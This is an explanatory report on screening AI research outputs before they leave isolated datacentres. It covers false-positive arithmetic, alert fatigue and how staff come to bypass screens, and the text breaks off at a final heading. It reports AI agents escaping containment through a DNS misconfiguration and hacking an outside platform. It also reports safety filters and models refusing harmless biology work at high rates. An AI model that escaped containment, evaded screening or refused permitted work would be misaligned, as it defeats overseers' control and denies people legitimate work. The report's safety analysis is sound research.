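# How staff come to bypass the screening of AI research outputs when it often blocks harmless work

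## What the screen is for and who handles its output

AI research agents are programs that carry out scientific work with little step-by-step direction. They search the literature, plan experiments, write and run code, and draft papers. Some of what they produce could help someone cause serious harm, so some proposals keep the agents in a datacentre with no connection to outside networks. Each paper, dataset or piece of code can leave the datacentre only after a check for hazardous content, called output screening.

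A screen can let hazardous work through or block harmless work. Blocking harmless work can also reduce safety, even though it releases nothing dangerous itself. Staff still need the blocked work, and if the screen stops them often enough, some will look for another way to get it. Work obtained that way goes unchecked, so a very strict screen can end up covering less of the work that gets out than a milder one would.

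### From submission to release

The agents work without an outside connection. When a piece of work is ready, an agent or a member of staff submits it for release, and the file goes into a holding area. An automated check reads the file and either releases it or flags it. A flagged file stays in the holding area until a human reviewer reads it and decides whether to release or withhold it. The system records each step.

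*SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific AI agents, includes an automated check that has the same reading task as this one, though it runs within the agents' own workflow and not at the boundary of a datacentre. A language model receives the current draft of a paper, a set of stored safety checks, and any warnings from the planning and experiment stages. It looks for "actionable hazardous details", such as synthesis routes, sensitive data and exploit code (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). It then returns a risk level, risk categories, a justification and a recommended action. Because the earlier warnings travel with the draft, a harmless paper could arrive already flagged just because its first plan looked alarming.

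A file counts as blocked as soon as it is flagged, even if the reviewer releases it a week later, because nobody outside can use it until the reviewer decides. A false positive is a harmless output that the screen blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. If staff submitted 200 harmless files and the screen blocked 30, the rate would be 15%. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous outputs that the screen blocks, so a screen that blocked nine out of ten hazardous files would have a sensitivity of 90%. A screen that blocked everything would have perfect sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 100%, so neither figure is very informative without the other. Precision is a different measure, the share of blocked outputs that are hazardous.

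### Why papers and code, and what counts as hazardous

According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, an agent that can search literature, design laboratory protocols, run code and order reagents has "dual-use surface by construction". An order for reagents takes effect as soon as the supplier receives it. If agents can produce only papers and code, they can't take direct actions like this, and a reviewer has time to examine their output before anyone else uses it. This reasoning applies less well to code than to papers, because code acts as soon as somebody runs it, and a reviewer who reads a long program may still not know everything it will do.

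Dual-use content is research content with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses gene therapy as its example, since the knowledge behind a therapy may also help someone engineer a pathogen. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues inverted a model for finding medicines so that it generated lethal compounds. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use to some degree, so a screen that stopped all of it would release very little. The screen therefore targets only "hazardous" content, meaning content that would give real help to someone attempting serious harm, such as working instructions that the person could not easily find elsewhere.

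That line is hard to draw from the text of a file. Suppose an agent drafts a paper on gene therapy for an inherited liver disease. In the treatment, a virus that can no longer multiply carries a working copy of a gene into the patient's cells. The draft discusses how well the virus enters those cells, how the immune system responds and how a laboratory can produce enough of it. A paper on making a pathogen more dangerous would cover the same topics in much the same vocabulary. Telling the two apart requires knowing which virus the draft concerns, what it can still do, and how much of the method is new.

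### The people on either side of the decision

Four groups of staff have a stake in what happens to the liver paper.

The operator is a member of staff who runs the agents, reads their results or needs those results for work. The operator can submit a released paper, build on it or show it to colleagues. A wrong block delays the operator by days or weeks, and it is particularly irritating because the operator has usually read the paper already and believes it is harmless. The operator may be right, but also has the most to gain from believing so.

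The reviewer decides whether to release flagged files and gains little from releasing one, apart from a shorter queue. A wrong block leads to a complaint, but a wrong release could end the reviewer's career and do far worse harm to other people, so an unsure reviewer has good personal reasons to withhold a file. The volume of files adds to the difficulty. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that the ethics boards which now approve experiments may face substantially more proposals once AI systems write them, and reviewers at the boundary of a datacentre would be in a similar position.

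Security staff run the boundary around the isolated system, keep the records and investigate when something goes wrong. They care about containment integrity, the extent to which whatever leaves the system has passed the required review and been recorded. Each release through the proper route gives them a complete log entry. A wrong block harms them only later, if the operator stops submitting files and the log no longer matches what has left.

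The manager is responsible for both the research and its safety. Released outputs give the manager results to report, but deadlines are missed when the screen wrongly blocks work. The manager also decides how many reviewers to employ, and may find it convenient not to ask how a result that was running late arrived on time.

These are inferences from what each job involves, not measurements, but they suggest that wrong blocks mostly burden people who have no say in the decision.

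### Bypass by staff and escape by an AI system

Bypass means taking content out without the required review, whether the staff member is a spy or a researcher who wants to finish a slide before a meeting. Motive matters for discipline and prevention, but the content leaves unreviewed either way. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal on protecting AI systems from state attackers, lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways past a primary security system, along with configuration errors and weaker login methods. Such a copy creates the same weakness whether an operator makes it for convenience or an attacker plants it.

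Escape is a different problem, in which the AI system itself gets past the barrier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company now trains its most advanced models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Even there, a model found a way out through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI paused this training on 20 September, used its own agents to search for further weaknesses, and resumed on 1 October after strengthening the containment.

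Engineers can respond to an escape by repairing the flaw that the software used, but no repair to the software will stop an operator from remembering a blocked result and repeating it to a colleague. The rest of the subject concerns the operator.

### What the SL5 Standard specifies

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies isolated networks for AI research. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber attackers. A primary use case is an AI company that is close to automating its own research.

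The network in the draft is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to external networks. Separate enclaves inside it hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying the weights out would take impractically long. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly. Papers and code should easily be small enough, which is another reason to favour them as outputs.

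The draft has much less on the content of outgoing work. Thiergart and colleagues count model outputs among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them to copy or reverse-engineer a model. They set no rule for checking an outgoing paper for hazardous science. The full screening sequence applies to incoming data, which waits in a separate staging area while automated detection looks for poisoned training data and other attacks on the models. Suspicious items go into quarantine, where a person reviews them and clears or rejects them. The organisation may review everything in quarantine or only a sample, depending on "operational capacity and false positive rates".

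The draft's rule screens incoming data rather than outputs, and it already allows for a shortage of reviewers. The draft may lack a rule for outgoing data because this version covers only measures that need years of preparation, not because the task force considered one and rejected it. Such a rule would fit in the draft, since the US government control it adapts for incoming data also covers information that is "inappropriate for release from the source network".

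The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Critical operations on the protected models need two approvals. Thiergart and colleagues also describe misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a "distinct form of insider threat", and leave measures specific to it for later versions. All these measures are meant to prevent theft and sabotage. They may well catch an honest operator who bypasses the screen because a file is blocked and a deadline is near, but they do nothing to ease that pressure. Other official guidance goes no further. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards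 and Technology, leaves personnel to a separate initiative.

Thiergart and colleagues want operational effectiveness as well as security, so they allow AI-written experiments to run without full human review in confined machines outside the enclaves. Inside the enclaves, all code must be tested and signed, and staff may not use interactive coding tools. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in its mission statement, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that reaching SL5 while maintaining productivity "demands unprecedented coordination" across the industry. Neither document gives a figure for the loss of productivity.

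Early experience suggests that the loss is real. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that higher security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for facilities that run finished models behind one-way data links, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit its general use. The constraints and delays come from isolation rather than output screening, but they mean that an operator in such a facility is already working more slowly before the screen blocks anything.

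### Borrowing evidence from other settings

There appears to be no published study of staff who work with this kind of screening. The evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about prescriptions, office security, classified government work, and secure data services, where analysts study confidential records inside a closed system. How far findings from these settings apply to AI research screening depends on three things.

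One distinction is whether the control warns people or blocks them. Someone who sees a warning can dismiss it and carry on, but someone who is blocked has to wait, give up or find a way around the block. Studies of how often people dismiss warnings are therefore more relevant to the reviewer, who can overrule a flag, than to the operator, who cannot. The operator's position is closer to that of staff whose work has been stopped.

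Staff can also bypass a screen more easily if they can read what it blocks. When an email filter holds back a message, the recipient has not seen it and so cannot repeat it. An operator who reads results inside the isolated system can remember them and repeat them outside. A separate RAND report describes a similar difficulty with algorithmic insights, the ideas that make AI models cheaper to train. These exist in "code, documentation, communications, and human knowledge", so an organisation cannot lock them up on one server as it can with weights. A datacentre could stop operators from carrying results out in memory by forbidding them to read results before release, but they could then no longer tell the reviewer when a block was wrong.

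The last consideration is how severe one miss would be. A missed prescription error may injure one patient, and a badly checked table of statistics may expose the records of some of the people in it. Instructions for a dangerous pathogen could harm a very large number of people, and nobody can recall them after release. A hospital whose staff ignore warnings can switch many of them off and accept a few more errors. Hospital findings on how people respond to false alarms may apply to an AI datacentre, but a hospital's tolerance for misses does not.

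## Why most blocked outputs turn out to be harmless

A screen can catch nearly every hazardous file and still block mostly harmless ones, because hazardous work is rare. If harmless files outnumber hazardous ones by 200 to 1 and the screen blocks 5% of the harmless files, it will block about ten harmless files for every hazardous one it catches.

### Working out precision

Precision depends on the share of outputs that are hazardous (p), the screen's sensitivity (s) and its false-positive rate (f). Out of N outputs, pN are hazardous, and the screen blocks psN of those. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the screen blocks (1 − p)fN of them. Dividing the hazardous blocks by all the blocks gives the precision, and N cancels out:

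precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a datacentre submits 1,000 outputs a week for release, and 0.5% of them are hazardous. The screen blocks 95% of hazardous outputs and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it blocks 4.75 of the 5 hazardous outputs and 49.75 of the 995 harmless ones, so about 9% of its 54.5 weekly blocks are correct. If only 0.05% of outputs are hazardous, about 1% of the same screen's blocks are correct.

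Better sensitivity would barely raise the screen's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. A screen that caught every hazardous output would still have a precision of about 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% would raise precision to 16%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.5%, which is roughly the share of outputs that are hazardous.

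If 20 operators share the 1,000 outputs equally, each sees nearly three blocks a week, but a correct block about once a month.

| Hazardous share | Correct blocks a week | Wrong blocks a week | Precision | Each operator meets a correct block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | every two weeks |
| 0.5% | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% | about once a month |
| 0.05% | 0.475 | 49.98 | 1% | about every ten months |

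With a hazardous share of 0.5%, any ten blocks in a row have about a 40% chance of all being wrong. Hazardous outputs probably cluster in a few projects, so most operators would see a higher share of wrong blocks than the average. An operator who works on crop genetics might never see a correct block. An operator who does see one may not recognise it, because reviewers have good reason not to explain exactly what made a file dangerous.

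*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same argument in computer security, about software that scans a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than its ability to detect attacks does.

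Axelsson assumed his figures for illustration, and hazardous research is probably much more common than one output in 50,000. But he also expected false alarms to become a bigger problem, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks. AI agents could have the same effect on research screening. If they doubled the number of harmless papers but not hazardous ones, the hazardous share would roughly halve, and a larger share of the blocked papers would be harmless.

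### Measured over-blocking in biology

The 5% false-positive rate is an assumption, and there appears to be no published rate for a screen that checks finished AI research. The closest measurements are of how often AI models refuse harmless biology requests.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two sets of tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research but often contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind to a component of cobra venom, as antivenom researchers do. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional requests that look ordinary but hide a hazard in attached data. For example, the agent must recognize from a sequence file that the protein it is helping to produce is toxic. The team ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task.

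Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. The two rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91), and Wintermute and colleagues infer that both depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it.

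If a screen blocks harmless and hazardous work at the same rate, s and f cancel in the formula and precision equals p, so a blocked file is no more likely to be hazardous than one picked at random. If it blocks harmless work at a higher rate, a blocked file is less likely to be hazardous than a random one. A screen should do better on an ordinary mix of research than on these tasks, because the specialists chose harmless tasks that look risky and hid the hazards on purpose. Wintermute and colleagues also regard the Routine tasks only as work that journals already publish, not as perfectly safe.

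Most of the refusals came from filters that the AI companies run before a task reaches the model. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when asked only to do the work. In one such test, however, GPT-5.5 itself declined 20% of the Routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter stopped. Closer reading may find more hazards, but in this small sample it also produced false positives.

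A second benchmark gives a milder picture. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 questions to 52 models, ten times each. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions, including 398 that a model should refuse when a member of the public asks them and 144 that it should answer. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share.

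At that model's error rates, a screen checking the 1,000 weekly outputs, of which 0.5% are hazardous, would block about 240 a week, and about 2% of the blocked outputs would be hazardous. This is probably too pessimistic, because the model's wrong refusals clustered in topics close to dangerous ones, and the benchmark deliberately includes many of those. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes over-refusal of legitimate science as a minority failure among general-access models.

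A model can refuse more dangerous questions without wrongly refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. If its false-positive rate were 2%, about 16% of the outputs it blocked in the 1,000-output case would be hazardous, and it would miss more than one hazardous output a week. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so Marshall and colleagues recommend repeated measurement. A datacentre that bought its screen from an outside supplier would also need to test it repeatedly.

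The two benchmarks give different refusal rates mainly because their harmless material differs. A Claude Opus model refused 74% of the Routine research tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark, but the Opus model that refused the most harmless questions in Marshall and colleagues' benchmark refused only about 21% of them. AI-written papers are more like the research tasks, which are long and technical and include data. A false-positive rate measured on short questions may therefore underestimate how often screening would block harmless papers.

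### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Users of a widely available model encountered the same problem in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and a less capable model answers any request that one of them flags. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but acknowledged that they covered most requests about biology and chemistry.

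Complaints began almost at once. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, said the classifier fired in a session where his only input was "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards kept even the simplest biology questions from reaching the model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported.

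*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous user's test from around the launch, used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable model that took over blocked requests at the time, answered all 120. The test was small and covered only one point in time.

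These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier fired in all of those and no others, the average over all sessions would be 4%, but a biologist would be blocked every time. The average also includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A datacentre would make a similar mistake if it reported one rate for all outputs when most of the blocks affected a virology group.

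*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed in August that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and had expected many false positives. The company had since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in its own tests. Most of the benefit went to health and educational questions. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a large fraction of dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and drug design still trigger the safeguards, and Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research.

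Anthropic intends to block those professional requests, so it doesn't count them as false positives, but a virologist with a harmless project would. Two people can therefore give very different false-positive rates for the same screen if one counts only blocked outputs whose topic wasn't on the list and the other counts every blocked output that wasn't dangerous.

### Refusing a request and withholding a finished output

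All these measurements are of requests, whereas a screen at the boundary of a datacentre checks finished work, where a wrong block does more harm. Someone whose request is refused loses a few minutes and can reword it, and a Fable 5 user usually still gets an answer from a less capable model. When a screen withholds a finished paper, the organisation has already paid for the research, the operator may have read the results, and no weaker substitute exists.

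Screening finished papers could be more or less accurate than screening requests. A paper gives a good screen more evidence, because it shows what the agent did, while a request only suggests what somebody might do with the answer. But a long paper also has more passages that could trigger a false alarm. If a paper has 100 passages and each independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly triggering the screen, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The real figure would differ because passages in the same paper aren't independent, but a tiny false-alarm rate per passage can still add up to a substantial rate per paper.

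Refusals also increase the proportion of blocks that are wrong. If the agents decline most hazardous tasks, the datacentre is safer, but a smaller share of the finished outputs is hazardous. Suppose refusals prevent nine-tenths of the hazardous work and none of the harmless work. A hazardous share of 0.5% then falls to about 0.05%, and the precision of the screen drops from 9% to 1%.

### How much research is hazardous

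Nobody has measured what share of AI research outputs is hazardous. The nearest evidence comes from biology papers by human scientists. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed. A search for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms matched 2,361 papers (4.5%). An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the newest 1,000 of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and gave 232 papers an average of 3 or more on at least one criterion.

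If those 1,000 papers are typical of all the matches, and the keyword search missed nothing, about 1% of the papers on the server would qualify. If only the nine criteria based on official categories of concerning dual-use research are counted, 114 papers qualify, which would be about 0.5% of the server. Only 13 papers reached the threshold in all three groups of criteria, which also cover pathogens with pandemic potential and details such as production methods, and these would be about 0.06% of the server. The two hazardous shares in the 1,000-output case are close to these last two estimates, but this is only weak support, because the study counted signs of dual-use content and did not establish that any paper was hazardous.

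The scores also depended heavily on which model did the scoring. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average of 1.16, while gpt-oss:120b gave the same papers 0.19. GPT-4.1's three runs agreed well enough for tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the scores on a large scale, and they did not read the methods sections, where working details usually appear. A datacentre would also have its own mix of subjects. If biology made up a tenth of its output and nothing else was hazardous, all these shares would fall by a factor of ten.

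An organisation could try to measure the share of outputs that are hazardous by having experts read a random sample. The sample should include files that the screen released, because counting only blocked files would leave out any hazardous ones it missed. It would also have to be large. If experts read 1,000 random outputs and found nothing hazardous, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. If the true share were 0.05%, they would have to read about 20,000 outputs to find ten hazardous ones.

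Even a careful reader can't always tell whether a particular output is harmless. In September 2026 Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the company had closed several accounts after users concealed their location and the purpose of their work. One scientist had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity, and Anthropic could not tell whether the intentions were benign. A reviewer in a datacentre knows who the operator is, but anyone may read a paper after its release. A project can also be hazardous as a whole when each of its files looks harmless, so the share of blocked work that counts as harmless depends on whether one counts files or projects.

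### The case for accepting wrong blocks

A screen with low precision can still be useful. In the 1,000-output case, a reviewer who reads the 54.5 flagged files sees nearly all the hazardous work while reading about a twentieth of the outputs. A flagged file is about 17 times as likely to be hazardous as a random one. Since the reviewer can release the harmless files, a wrong block usually only delays the work.

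Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm a missed hazard would do. If 0.5% of outputs are hazardous, the screen makes about 10.5 wrong blocks for each correct one, so it is worthwhile if releasing a hazardous output would do more than 10.5 times the harm of a wrong block. If 0.05% are hazardous, the figure is about 105. A wrong block may delay an operator by a week, while instructions for a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people, so the screen is easy to defend even if only 1% of its blocks are correct. Anthropic defended its launch filters on similar grounds, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

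Critics dispute how much harm a block prevents. The biologist writing for Cremieux objects that nobody has shown empirically that current AI models make mass murder easier than other technologies do. A block also achieves little if the same information is available elsewhere, and Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of their 398 dangerous questions. The objection about availability is strong for a model that repeats textbook knowledge but weaker for a datacentre whose agents produce new results, since a new and dangerous method may not be available anywhere else.

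The calculation also assumes that a blocked file stays inside until a reviewer has read it. It counts 4.75 hazardous files a week as stopped, but the true number is lower if operators take any of those files out without review. Operators may be more likely to do this once they have learned to expect wrong blocks.

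## How frequent false alarms change people's responses

People who get many false alarms tend to respond less to later alarms, including true ones. Researchers call this decline alert fatigue. In a datacentre, it could affect both operators, whose blocked files are mostly harmless, and reviewers, who have to read those files.

### Three explanations of alert fatigue

Habituation means that people stop noticing a signal they have met many times, as they stop hearing a ticking clock. If habituation causes alert fatigue, people should respond less to an alert the more they see it, even if it is always right. Changing the alert's appearance should restore some of the response.

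Overloaded people notice the alerts but have too little time or attention to sort the useful ones from the rest. If overload is the cause, they should respond to a smaller share of alerts when several arrive together or the work is complicated, and a larger share in a quiet week.

In reasonable discounting, people learn how often an alert is right and give it about that much weight. Their response should then depend on the alert's precision, regardless of how new the alert is or how rested they are.

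The remedies differ too. A datacentre could redesign its flags to counter habituation, or hire more reviewers to counter overload. Neither would reduce discounting much unless the screen also made fewer mistakes.

### Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*). About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

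This supports discounting, but matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is rarely the best policy. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them, the student makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. But if missing a true alarm is much worse than checking a false one, the student should respond to all of them. So it is reasonable for people to discount alarms that are often false, though they may discount them by the wrong amount.

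A reviewer who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true would release most of the hazardous files that the screen had caught. In the earlier case of 1,000 weekly outputs, about 9% of the flagged files were hazardous. If the reviewer properly read a random 9% of the flagged files and released the rest, they would stop an average of about 0.4 of the 4.75 hazardous files caught each week.

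Real reviewers probably wouldn't go that far. The 9% figure is well below the lowest reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested, and people don't always fully discount unreliable warnings. In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students did a detection task with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to useless ones throughout the experiment.

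Meyer's results also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is none. In theory, compliance should depend on how often the system's alerts are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct.

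Compliance with flags and reliance on releases can differ greatly for the same screen. In the 1,000-output case, the screen releases about 945 files a week without a flag, and only about one in 3,800 of those is hazardous. Staff would have good grounds to doubt any particular flag and to trust any particular release. In several experiments, however, false alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, so when a screen often blocks harmless work, staff may also trust its correct releases less.

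A system that gives more false alarms can still help its users. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In one experiment the alert system made as many false alarms as misses, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some increase in false alarms is justified because misses appear to be harmful. But 72% of the alerts from the basic version of the second system were true (42 of 58), about eight times the precision of the screen in the 1,000-output case.

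### Doctors and drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug interactions. Doctors can usually override a warning and prescribe the drug anyway. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates can exceed 90%, and overriding can become a habit that leads doctors to miss true alerts.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined all 7,098 drug-interaction alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode about 92% of them. The reasons they gave most often were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some may have picked the quickest reason to enter, but others were probably following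 the advice.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tests the explanations most directly. It uses three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The software produced about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

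Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to 14%. They were a further 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year did not accept fewer reminders.

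The effect of extra reminders is consistent with overload, although workload itself made no difference. The effect of repeated reminders fits discounting at least as well as overload, because repeats rarely contain anything new for the clinician, though Ancker and colleagues attribute this effect to overload too. They found little sign of habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and the season probably explains the drop. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and an earlier study they cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

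Ancker and colleagues ran an observational study and could not check which overrides were mistakes. Their figures therefore show that clinicians accepted fewer alerts, but not whether patients received worse care.

One clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. Datacentre staff could likewise report little fatigue in a survey because they didn't rely on the screening.

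Clinicians accept alerts more often when the alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break those drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of habituation over five years. They accepted only 40% of alerts about patients who had taken such a drug before, and nearly all of the others. That looks like discounting, because doctors have reason to doubt a warning about a drug the patient has already tolerated.

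### Security analysts

Analysts in security operations centres monitor an organisation's network for attacks and decide which alarms to pursue. Their work is similar to that of people who review AI research outputs, because in both jobs software flags an item and a person decides whether the danger is real.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. The samples were small, and senior managers helped recruit the participants.

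Most of the alarms behind that estimate were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detected what it was set to detect but the cause was innocent. One client sold a folding side table known as a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words. Reviewers of AI research outputs would be in the same position if their screen flagged every paper containing the name of a dangerous virus.

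The distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues note that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives could honestly say that false positives aren't a significant problem and still spend most of the day on harmless alarms.

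Even so, analysts can often judge alarms well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. They knew the researchers were watching, so they may be less accurate on an ordinary working day. If reviewers are similar, an operator who asks why a paper is still blocked may get a poor explanation even when the decision is right.

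### Users of coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software, and many ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

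Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Habituation would predict the late decline, but so would discounting, since a tester who has seen 50 safe requests has good evidence that the next will be safe. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points and do not track anyone's attention over time.

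The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. Users can improve a plan, whereas a permission request mostly delays work they already want done. They may be rejecting plans for poor quality rather than for safety, though.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command would not damage their own projects. Reviewers of research outputs would know that their whole job was to find hazards, and would presumably be more careful. But if they did no better than the testers, they would release about four of the 4.75 hazardous files the screen flagged each week.

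### Controllers who kept responding

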